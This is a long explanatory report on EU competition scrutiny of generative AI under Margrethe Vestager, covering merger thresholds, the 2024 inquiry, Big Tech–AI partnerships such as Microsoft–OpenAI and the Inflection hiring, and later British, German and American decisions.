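# Margrethe Vestager's competition scrutiny of generative AI and Big Tech partnerships

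## Vestager's powers over AI companies and how she used them

Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician, was the European Union's competition commissioner from November 2014 to the end of November 2024. She was responsible for competition policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and oversaw DG Competition, the department that investigates mergers and anticompetitive conduct. Her last two years in office coincided with the boom in generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. The companies that built it relied heavily on a few much larger ones for money and computing power. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, according to a speech by Vestager reprinted in IEU Monitoring (2024). During 2023 and 2024 she tried to establish whether these ties harmed competition, and which of them the law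 allowed her to examine. Teresa Ribera, until then a Spanish government minister, succeeded her on 1 December 2024, when the new European Commission took office.

### From chips to apps

Most of the competition questions about generative AI concern who controls which part of its long supply chain. The chain starts with specialised chips. Developers need thousands of them to train and run a large model, and the biggest manufacturer is the American company Nvidia. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, a 2024 paper by three DG Competition officials (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori), reported that buyers waited nearly twelve months for Nvidia's H100 chip at the end of 2023. The wait later fell to three or four months, but a single chip still cost up to $30,000 or $40,000.

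A developer can install such chips in a data centre or rent capacity from a cloud provider. Both options are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Developers also need very large amounts of good data. Much of the early training relied on public data, but uncertainty about copyright has made that source less secure, and few start-ups without a rich backer can afford the fees publishers charge for their archives. Data generated by other AI models can replace only some of the real data. Skilled engineers are also scarce, and start-ups that offer them shares have to compete with the salaries at large American firms.

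These inputs are used to build a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many different products. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish the trained model for others to adapt, while others sell access without releasing it. Even after training, every answer to a user takes more computing, so the cost of serving one more customer is high by the standards of software. Kowalski and colleagues saw this as a real difference from older digital markets that favours well-funded companies.

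Users usually reach a model through a chatbot, an office program, a search engine or a phone, and the owner of that product decides which model it uses. By 2024 developers were also making models small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, which gave phone makers a say in which models people used.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft work at nearly every stage of generative AI, renting out cloud computing, developing their own models and selling finished products to businesses and consumers. Smaller developers often sign partnerships with them. According to press reports cited by Kowalski and colleagues, Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, and Amazon's with the American developer Anthropic, supplied computing at cost in return for access to the start-up's technology. The large firm may be its partner's supplier, investor, distributor and competitor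 at once. Such a partnership can help a newcomer enter the market, but it can also lead to foreclosure, which in competition law means shutting rivals out of the supplies or customers they need to compete.

### What the law requires before the Commission can act

Vestager could examine Big Tech's partnerships with AI companies under merger control, the EU treaty's bans on anticompetitive conduct, or the Digital Markets Act. Each applies under different conditions, so one may cover a deal that another does not.

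Merger control rests on the EU Merger Regulation, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004). It covers only a "concentration", a deal that lastingly changes who controls a business. Control means being able to exercise "decisive influence" over a company, whether through shares, assets, contracts "or any other means". A firm can therefore gain control of part of a business without buying any shares. Investing billions in a company does not necessarily give the investor control of it.

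A concentration must also meet one of two turnover tests, which the European Commission sets out in *Mergers procedures*. The main test requires the merging firms to have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each in the EU. The alternative test lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million, but also requires that, in each of at least three member states, the firms together have more than €100 million in turnover and at least two of them have more than €25 million each. A deal fails both tests if every firm makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same member state. The thresholds remain in force, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, confirms that no sector has special ones.

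The second half of the main test is the harder one for AI start-ups to meet. Suppose a company with €200 billion in worldwide sales buys a laboratory that sold €30 million of services in Europe last year. Their combined sales far exceed €5 billion, but only the buyer exceeds €250 million in the EU, and the laboratory is also too small for the alternative test. The price makes no difference, even if the buyer pays tens of billions. If a buyer takes over only part of a company, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side.

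Companies must notify the Commission of any deal above the thresholds and wait for clearance before completing it. Officials must decide whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. They have 25 working days for an initial review, which settles more than 90% of cases. If they open an in-depth investigation, they have a further 90 working days, which can be extended. National authorities normally handle deals below the thresholds, but a member state can ask the Commission to review one, through an Article 22 referral, if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in that state's territory.

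The treaty bans have no turnover thresholds and apply whether or not one company has gained control of another. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 101 prohibits agreements between independent companies that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. Dominance alone is lawful, so the Commission has to prove abuse under Article 102. An exclusive supply contract between a cloud provider and an AI developer could in principle fall under either article.

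The European Commission can open an Article 102 case after a complaint or on its own initiative. According to its procedural factsheet *Competition* (2021), it must first determine whether the company is dominant, which requires defining the market. Sales were a poor guide to market power in generative AI because many foundation models earned little money in 2024. Kowalski and colleagues suggested other measures: the number of users, the volume of text a model processes, the computing power used to produce its answers, the number of downloads, or how often other companies' software calls on it. They offered these as starting hypotheses, since only a full investigation can define a market.

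A dominant company can also defend its conduct by arguing that the benefits outweigh the harm. The European Commission (2026) addressed four conditions for this defence in its guidelines of 3 September 2026 on such conduct. The efficiencies must be verifiable, consumers must receive a fair share of them, the conduct must be indispensable to achieving them, and effective competition must remain.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on very large digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, without requiring the Commission to define a market or prove an abuse each time. According to the Council of the European Union, a gatekeeper has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion over the past three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. It also has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and it runs a "core platform service", such as a search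 engine or an operating system, in at least three member states.

In September 2023 the Commission named the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. The decisions covered 22 services and gave the companies six months to comply, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*. OpenAI and Nvidia were not designated, and the act did not list generative AI as a core platform service. Vestager nonetheless read it as covering AI that a gatekeeper had built into a listed service, such as a search engine or a social network. Kowalski and colleagues added that an AI company might one day qualify as a gatekeeper if it offered a core platform service and met the criteria. They conceded that the act would leave gaps, particularly for companies the Commission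 had not designated.

### The inquiry, March 2023 to September 2024

Vestager first raised the subject in public on 2 March 2023, at a competition conference in Brussels about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though generative AI was not yet her main theme. Foo's *EU's Vestager says scrutiny of competition in metaverse already needed*, published by Reuters, reported the speech as a warning about the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds. The law firm Linklaters quoted her as saying it was also time to ask "how something like ChatGPT may change the equation". Her officials had already begun to look at language models, according to Bloomberg's *Metaverse, AI in EU's Antitrust Crosshairs, Vestager Warns* (2023). She wanted them to plan ahead because enforcement and law-making "will always be slower than market developments".

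On 5 September 2023, Vestager took unpaid leave from her post, as EU rules required, to run for president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. Her fellow commissioner Didier Reynders took charge of competition, The National (2023) reported. In *EU Competition policy*, a speech at a New York conference later that month, Guersent (2023) told the audience that Reynders could not rearrange his schedule to attend, so he had come instead as DG Competition's most senior official. The bank's governors chose another candidate, and Vestager returned to her post.

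The inquiry proper began on 9 January 2024, when the Commission published two calls for contributions, one on virtual worlds and one on generative AI, and invited interested parties to reply by 11 March. It also sent a first round of questions to several large digital companies, which it did not name. The Commission disclosed in its announcement, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), that it was examining agreements between large digital companies and AI developers, and checking whether the Merger Regulation might cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

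The European Commission's *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI* asked twelve optional questions about generative AI. These included which inputs a developer needs, what keeps newcomers out, which parts of the supply chain would capture most of the revenue, whether open-source models compete effectively with proprietary ones, and whether companies present at several stages have an advantage. One question about partnerships asked why large companies invest in small AI providers and how that will affect competition. The last two asked whether EU competition law and the Commission's investigative methods needed to change. The ten questions on virtual worlds covered similar topics, including whether companies would carry existing market power into the new markets.

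DG Competition received about 120 replies on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. Most of the generative AI replies came from companies or their representatives, and the rest came from academics, civil society groups, law firms and public authorities. The replies were therefore a good source on how the industry worked, but many came from firms with a commercial stake in what the Commission did next, and officials could not compel anyone to answer.

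The Commission can also send requests for information, which are formal questions addressed to particular companies. Sending them does not by itself open a case. In March 2024 it sent requests under the antitrust rules to several large technology companies. Vestager later named Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok among the recipients, all part of groups the Commission had already designated as gatekeepers. After reading the answers, her officials prepared further questions about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI and Google's deal to put a small AI model on Samsung phones.

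She announced those follow-up requests on 28 June 2024, at a DG Competition workshop held to discuss the replies. *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden, described panels on virtual worlds, generative AI and the role of competition enforcement. The speakers on the generative AI panel were a competition lawyer from Google, the general counsel of Mistral AI, a data scientist from the drug maker Novo Nordisk and a professor of software engineering. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia had no speaker on it. Benoît Cœuré, president of the French competition authority, presented an opinion on generative AI that his agency had published the same day. In her closing speech Vestager mentioned "a number of other preliminary antitrust investigations" into AI-related markets, without naming their targets.

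The resulting policy brief, by Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, came out on 19 September, two months after the Commission signed a joint statement on AI competition with the American and British authorities. The brief draws on the replies, the workshop, interviews and DG Competition's own market investigations. It sets out five kinds of competition risk and ways to analyse them under existing law.

The brief is not Commission policy, although DG Competition published it and it often describes what DG Competition is doing or intends to do. Its first page states that the authors alone are responsible for its contents, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024) stated that it "does not represent a position taken by the Commission". A company could not rely on it as a promise, and Vestager's successor was free to take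 a different view. Where the brief reports a formal Commission position, as on Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, the authority for that position is the Commission's own announcement.

On 17 September, two days before the brief appeared, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen nominated Ribera to take over competition policy from Vestager, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Teresa Ribera proposed to lead DG Competition* (2024) reported. Ribera's portfolio, as described in the European Commission's *Teresa Ribera*, includes faster enforcement of the competition rules, action under the DMA and a review of the merger guidelines.

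## The arguments for and against acting early

### Vestager's case

Vestager believed that generative AI was arriving in an economy where a few companies already held too much power, and that competition authorities would lose their best chance to act if they waited. She argued this most fully in her workshop speech of June 2024, which IEU Monitoring reprinted. Twenty years earlier, she said, the digital economy was just beginning and officials were still working out what the internet was. Now they had to start from existing market power, because search, e-commerce and social networks were "almost monopolized".

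She also argued that markets can tip during a technological change. A market tips when more users make the leading company's product better, and the better product attracts more users, until rivals cannot catch up. An authority that steps in afterwards may stop the leader's misconduct, but it cannot easily bring back the start-ups that failed in the meantime.

In 2024 it was unclear how likely AI markets were to tip toward one dominant firm. Kowalski and colleagues reported that the companies and experts who answered DG Competition were unsure how strong network effects would be. Developers cannot keep adding new conversations to a model's basic training, because repeating the training is too expensive and slow. They can still learn from users' corrections and uploaded documents, and a chatbot becomes more attractive with each outside service it connects to. If these effects are strong, an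 early leader may pull away from its rivals. Waiting is less dangerous if they are weak, because customers can then switch easily to a better model.

Vestager's worry about leverage depended less on such forecasts. A company that is powerful in one market can extend that power into another by selling two products only as a bundle, denying rivals something they need, or making it hard for customers to leave. Kowalski and colleagues pointed out that the Commission had already pursued Google for such conduct, once for favouring its own shopping service in search results and once over the conditions it attached to its Android phone software. They expected the same legal reasoning to apply to generative AI.

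Vestager acknowledged that partnerships between large companies and AI start-ups gave developers components they needed, and the Commission generally considered them good for competition. She called the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership a "win-win" for the two companies. But she was concerned that some deals could entrench a company's position, especially through exclusive rights. She spoke of sharpening the authorities' tools but did not ask for a new competition law for AI, insisting that the basic principles were the same for machine learning as for cement.

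### Five risks and three benefits

Her officials sorted these concerns into five types of risk. One is that a large company keeps chips, cloud capacity, data or skilled staff for itself and its partners, for instance by refusing to rent its cloud to developers of competing models. Another arises when AI products reach customers. The owner of an online marketplace for AI models could display its own model above those of its competitors.

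Agreements between competitors can also do harm if the companies exchange commercially sensitive information or promise not to hire each other's engineers. In a margin squeeze, a company supplies its own competitors and sets prices that leave them unable to make a profit. For example, a cloud provider might charge a developer €9 for the computing behind a month of chatbot use and sell its own chatbot for €10 a month. If the developer matched that price, it would have €1 left for all its other costs.

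The last risk is an acquisition that removes a young competitor. The buyer may shut down the product it has bought (a "killer acquisition") or stop developing its own product because it now has someone else's (a "reverse killer acquisition").

Kowalski and colleagues presented all five as possibilities, not as findings about any company. They also named three benefits that officials would have to weigh against the harm. Partners may combine complementary skills and assets to make something better than either could alone. They may spread technical knowledge across the market, which can lead to further innovation. When an input such as computing power is scarce, a partnership may lower its cost or reduce a developer's dependence on others.

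A single contract can both help and harm competition. If a cloud provider gives a start-up cheap computing in return for exclusive rights to its models, the discount may create a new competitor among model developers, while the exclusivity deprives other cloud providers of a product their customers want. Officials would then have to ask whether the start-up could have obtained the discount without granting exclusivity.

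### The joint statement of July 2024

British and American authorities shared much of this diagnosis. On 23 July 2024, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) promised in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* to use their powers against AI risks before these became "entrenched or irreversible harms". Sarah Cardell headed the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The American signatories were Jonathan Kanter, head of antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, and Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition agency.

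The four named three main risks:

- A few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need, and so gain outsized influence over the future of AI.
- Large digital firms could use their existing advantages, including control over distribution, to protect themselves from AI or turn it to their own benefit.
- Partnerships and investments could allow major firms to undermine or co-opt companies that threaten them, although some of these deals may do no harm.

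The signatories also set out three principles. "Fair dealing" means that firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude others. "Interoperability" means that AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the signatories said they would look closely at any claim that this endangered privacy or security. "Choice" means that customers should not be locked in to one supplier, and that companies should not use partnerships to avoid merger control. The signatories were also concerned that writers and other creators might have to accept poor terms if only a few AI companies were buying their work.

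None of this bound the authorities to act together. The signatories wrote that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent". They announced no joint investigation, set no deadline and adopted no common test for when a partnership counts as a merger. Their powers also differed. Only the British and American agencies committed to watching for AI practices that deceive consumers, because they also enforce consumer protection law. A company could therefore satisfy one of the four authorities and still face a case from another.

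### The case for waiting

Many in the industry thought those raising this alarm had misdescribed the market. In their replies to DG Competition, companies and others described generative AI as very dynamic, with a lot of research and many firms of different sizes along the supply chain. Some developers released their models for free. Engineers changed jobs freely, and Kowalski and colleagues found no widespread use of contracts barring them from joining a competitor.

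Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group wary of antitrust intervention, saw little reason to base AI policy on the theory that the large platforms' stores of data made them almost impossible to challenge. Critics had made that argument for years, but in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), Auer and Manne argued that it had recently failed, because OpenAI, which had no comparable store of user data, had released the chatbot that the platforms then hurried to match.

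Partnerships with large companies seemed to be part of this competition. Respondents told DG Competition that such investments gave small developers capital and helped them bring their products to market. Microsoft argued in its reply that only Google was strong at every stage from chips to an app store, and that everyone else had to rely on partnerships to compete. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is a serious one. If Microsoft's money made OpenAI a competitor to Google, an authority that discouraged such deals might protect Google, the best-established company.

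Frank Easterbrook, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, set out the economic principle behind this position in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that courts should worry more about condemning useful conduct than about missing harmful conduct. In his view, if courts fail to act against a monopoly, its high profits attract new competitors, who tend to correct the error. But a mistaken ruling can deter useful agreements for decades, and the loss goes unnoticed because the products that would have resulted never appear.

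Early intervention also relies on forecasts, which are often wrong. The metaverse, the main subject of Vestager's warning in March 2023, has not become the mass market its promoters expected. Some respondents to the Commission's questions on virtual worlds had argued that it was too early to assume competition problems there, and that the EU already had the tools to deal with any that arose.

Vestager largely agreed that existing law was sufficient but disagreed about how long an authority could safely wait. Easterbrook's argument depends on new competitors wearing down a monopoly within a reasonable time, and Vestager thought search and social networks showed that they often do not. Many AI developers can compete with each other while all renting computing power from the same few companies, so the number of start-ups does not establish whether waiting is safe.

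### The case for going further

Other critics thought Vestager's inquiry had come late and that she should use it to confront Microsoft. Ten organisations put this view to the Commission on 30 January 2024 in *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), from the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19. The other signatories included the Mozilla Foundation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Open Markets Institute and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies.

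The ten organisations blamed weak enforcement for the power of the large platforms. They said authorities had repeatedly failed to stop the platforms from gaining control of start-ups with little turnover, and that the same thing was now happening in AI. Microsoft presented partnerships as the way to compete with Google, but the organisations argued that they reduced competition, because firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic might in time have threatened Microsoft, Google and Amazon but were becoming dependent on them for money and infrastructure. They believed that only "acting early and aggressively" would prevent a few companies from extending their control to AI.

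The organisations designed their legal argument to apply whether or not Microsoft controlled OpenAI. They believed that Microsoft had gained decisive influence over OpenAI, which would bring the investment under merger control. Microsoft and OpenAI presented themselves as separate companies, but the organisations replied that, if so, the companies' agreements might restrict competition between them and so break Article 101.

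They wanted DG Competition to look beyond "carefully lawyered contractual terms" and find out how Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI worked in practice. They asked whether OpenAI could compete freely for its own customers, and whether Microsoft was steering OpenAI's research or getting technology that others could not. They also asked whether Microsoft had slowed its own AI development because it could use OpenAI's, as in a reverse killer acquisition. They were concerned that Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board could learn a competitor's plans.

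The submission relied on press reports and public statements because its signatories had not seen the contracts. It showed that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, but a company can depend on a supplier without being under its control. The lack of evidence of control was not a reason to reject the request, since an investigation is meant to obtain such evidence.

The signatories also rejected the assumption, mostly shared by the other two camps, that ever-larger models are inevitable. They called it a narrative promoted by the big companies. If good AI could be built on a much smaller scale, start-ups would need Big Tech's money less, and society would lose less from stopping a partnership.

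### What the FTC staff found

Within about six months of the joint statement, both American signatories had lost their posts. Kanter left the Justice Department in December 2024, and Khan's time as FTC chair ended when Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025. On 17 January, the FTC's staff had published a study of the kind of contracts under debate in Europe.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024, the agency had ordered all five companies to supply information, under a law that lets it study an industry without opening a case. Its staff could therefore read internal documents that the civil-society groups had never seen.

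The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to a post by the FTC's technology staff. Much of that money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend $4 billion or more on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had also committed billions to Microsoft's. The staff called this "circular spending" and saw it as one way for the cloud companies to limit their potential losses. At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions, but the internal documents suggested that several of the companies regarded the two as linked.

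The cloud companies received large shareholdings or rights to profits, and a share of certain revenues. Some could also expect to be consulted or told in advance about important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud, or sell customers a substantially better version directly. In return, the developers got discounted computing power and access to the cloud companies' customers. Engineers from one partner might work inside the other, and the cloud companies could see information about the developers' finances and how well their models performed.

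The FTC staff raised three concerns. The partnerships might make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to obtain. Contracts and technical obstacles might make it expensive for a developer to change cloud provider. The cloud companies might also use what they learned to build competing products.

These findings supported parts of each position. The partnerships did provide discounts and access to customers, as their defenders had claimed, and Anthropic had taken investment from two rival cloud companies, which reportedly held only non-voting shares. But the partnerships also involved restrictions and the flow of confidential information. The staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and they anonymised or redacted so much that readers often cannot tell which partnership a clause came from.

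Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chair on 20 January, issued a statement agreeing with the report in part and dissenting in part. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement and wrote one of her own. The lawyers Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025), in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, read the report and these statements together as a guide to the agency's future direction. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under Trump as uncertain.

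The joint statement contained little that the Europeans could hold the new American officials to, and Vestager had left by then. Further cooperation depended on whether her successor and the new American officials wanted it.

### Vestager's later emphasis on computing power

Vestager returned to the subject in September 2026 as a contributor to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Ben Bucknall, Noemi Dreksler, Philip Fox and four other researchers led the drafting. Vestager sat on the senior council, which reviewed drafts and gave strategic advice. Council members from outside industry also shared the lead on content. Contributors did not have to agree with every part, so the document is not a statement of her personal views.

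The strategy's best-known target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data-centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). Because the world total is growing too, Europe's capacity would have to grow sixfold even if global capacity only doubled by then. The strategy also proposed that willing member states use as leverage the parts of the supply chain that Europe already controls, above all the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

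Vestager's comments on the strategy were more about power between countries than between companies. "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers," she said. *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., carried the same warning and described a Europe at risk of deep dependence on American AI. The 15% target soon appeared in the Commission's AI plan, as *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) reported on 30 November. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

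This emphasis is consistent with her earlier one. Kowalski and colleagues had already listed public supercomputers as one thing that helps new developers compete, and by 2024 the EU's programme had put eight of them into service. More capacity would ease the shortage that makes start-ups seek rich partners. It could also weaken the large cloud companies, depending on who owns the new data centres and on what terms they rent them out.

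The strategy concentrates on securing access to foreign frontier AI, the most capable models available, because it estimates that a successful European project would be extremely expensive. This cost estimate counts against the hope that small-scale development could free start-ups from Big Tech. It also means that Europe would keep buying its most advanced AI from foreign companies and would still need to know whether they were treating customers and competitors lawfully.

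### Where the positions part

The legal disagreement is about what counts as control. A cloud company may hold no voting shares in a developer but supply its computing power, see its confidential plans and limit how it sells its models. It may also hire most of a start-up's staff. If such arrangements amount to a concentration, and an authority has jurisdiction over it, officials can examine the likely effects on competition without proving that anyone has broken the law. Otherwise the Commission must rely mainly on Articles 101 and 102.

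The factual disagreement is about whether competitors can find chips, cloud capacity and customers elsewhere on reasonable terms. If they can, an exclusive contract or a pre-installed model does little harm, but if they cannot, it may shut them out, even in a market with many start-ups.

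## When a partnership or a mass hiring counts as a merger

### What counts as control

EU merger control covers a partnership only if one firm gains lasting decisive influence over the other. Under the Commission's guidance on jurisdiction, that means the power to decide or block a company's main strategic choices, such as its budget, its business plan and the appointment of its senior managers. An investor with that power has control even if it never uses it. Vetoes that only protect a minority shareholder's investment, such as a veto over closing the company down, do not amount to control.

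A company can also depend so heavily on one supplier or lender that it has to follow that firm's wishes. Under the guidance, such dependence can amount to control, but normally only alongside some ownership link. Many AI partnerships involve both dependence and an ownership link.

Even when control has changed hands, an authority needs jurisdiction to review the deal. Vestager (2024), in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, treated jurisdiction as a separate question from control. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI raised doubts about control. The Commission was satisfied that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a concentration but had no power to review it.

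### Microsoft and OpenAI

The fullest public account of the OpenAI partnership is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023, including $1 billion in July 2019 and $10 billion under a new agreement in January 2023. This made Microsoft the largest investor but gave it few of an owner's usual rights. It could vote only on typical investor protections, and OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the management. Earlier agreements had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the parent's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right.

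On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later it said it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to join him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered jobs to any who wanted them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced. In December Microsoft gained the right to have a non-voting observer on the board.

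These events are evidence both for and against the view that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only at the last minute, which would be unlikely if it controlled the company. Yet it helped to reverse the decision within four days, even though it had no vote on the board.

Vestager's officials were already examining the question of control before Altman's dismissal. In her June 2024 workshop speech, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, she announced that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. In September she gave as her reason that Microsoft's investments did not change the structure of the market as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners, but she did not set out the evidence. Kowalski and colleagues called the conclusion preliminary and wrote that DG Competition was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny. Microsoft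 had never formally notified the partnership, so the companies did not receive the clearance that follows a full merger review.

British law sets a lower threshold. The CMA can review a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another's policy, and Microsoft acknowledged that it had held such influence since 2019. But the CMA did not investigate the 2019 investment, partly because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023, it again declined to investigate because it thought Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. By the time it opened an investigation on 8 December 2023, it was too late to review the original acquisition of influence. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained "de facto control", the ability to determine OpenAI's policy, which is much closer to the EU test.

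On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return, because OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. But it found that Microsoft could use its money, computing power and rights over OpenAI's technology to exert a high degree of influence. OpenAI had at first denied that Microsoft could even materially influence it, but in September 2024 it gave the CMA a different account, with examples of the levers Microsoft held over five critical inputs. The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision.

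The surviving examples are mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI reached an agreement with Apple and found new investors and other sources of computing power.

The CMA reached the same result as Vestager, but on later facts. During its fifteen-month investigation, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round that brought in outside investors, and the two companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing. The CMA relied particularly on the last of these changes and ruled only on the partnership "in its current form". Its decision therefore does not settle whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in November 2023. Because the CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction, it did not assess whether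 the partnership harmed competition.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft did not have to report its involvement in OpenAI as a merger. OpenAI had done little business in Germany until that year, and the authority saw no sign that the relationship had since deepened in a way that mattered for competition.

### How Microsoft took over Inflection's team

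Inflection, founded in 2022, had built a foundation model and a chatbot called Pi, which offered emotional support and advice. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the company's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Almost all of the staff went with them, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft did not buy the company but signed several agreements with it:

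- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged an existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- It agreed to lend some of the engineers back for a time to support what remained of Inflection.

The CMA withheld the sums, but the Bundeskartellamt later valued the deal at more than €400 million. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's customers or brand.

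The European Commission (2024) nevertheless considered the arrangements a concentration. In its view, Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Inflection continued to exist but had announced that it would shift its focus to its "AI studio" business. The Commission treated the agreements together as a structural change in the market, even though the licence was non-exclusive and no company had changed owner.

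The Commission based its case on the transfer of nearly all of Inflection's team to Microsoft, with the right to use the team's work, and on Inflection's change of business. This reasoning does not make every recruitment drive a merger. If Microsoft had hired a few researchers and Inflection had kept developing Pi, Inflection would have remained a competitor.

The deal was below the EU turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met the conditions for an Article 22 referral and invited member states to request one. Seven did, including the Netherlands. Martijn Snoep, chairman of the Dutch competition authority, said in ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that an investigation was needed because it remained to be seen whether the deal would do any harm.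 His officials were concerned that Microsoft had removed an innovative newcomer.

The European Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to accept the requests. On 3 September the EU's highest court ruled that member states could not make referrals of this kind. All seven member states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

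### The Illumina/Grail judgment

The ruling concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, which had bought Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below both the EU and the national thresholds. The Commission took the case under a new policy of accepting referrals from member states that had no power to review a deal themselves. The Court of Justice overturned that policy, holding that the Commission had no jurisdiction, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024).

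The judges found that EU legislators had written Article 22 mainly for member states without a merger law. It later also helped move cases to Brussels that several national authorities would otherwise have had to review in parallel. The judges saw no sign that the legislators had meant it to correct thresholds that missed important deals. In their view, if the thresholds no longer worked, it was for the legislators to change them.

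Legal certainty was central to the judgment. Companies need to know before they complete a deal whether they must notify it and to whom. With turnover thresholds, they can work this out from their own accounts. Under its policy, the Commission could still investigate a purchase after the buyer had confirmed that no European country required a filing. Critics had called these powers regulatory over-reach, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

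The Commission was concerned about deals involving start-ups that had almost no sales but might become serious competitors. Vestager accepted that the judgment had clarified the law, but insisted that such deals still needed examining.

These aims are easier to reconcile than they seem from the dispute. The companies objected to unpredictable review, and a threshold based on the price of the deal, like the one Germany already had, would be fairly predictable while still catching acquisitions of expensive start-ups.

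### What Britain and Germany decided about Inflection

The CMA had its own jurisdiction, so it did not need a referral. On 4 September 2024, the day after the Illumina/Grail judgment, it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review. It thought that hiring a team with relevant know-how might be enough, even without other assets, because AI models quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep improving them.

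Britain's CMA can review a merger if the firms together account for more than 25% of the supply of a product and the deal adds to that share. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites, and Inflection added no more than five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That influence, which was too old to review in the OpenAI case, therefore helped give the CMA jurisdiction over the Inflection deal.

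The CMA then cleared the deal. Pi had a very small share of British visits, and Inflection had not managed to add or keep many users. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. This is good evidence against the Dutch authority's fear of losing an important newcomer, at least in Britain. But the CMA could reach that view only because it could demand internal documents and question competitors.

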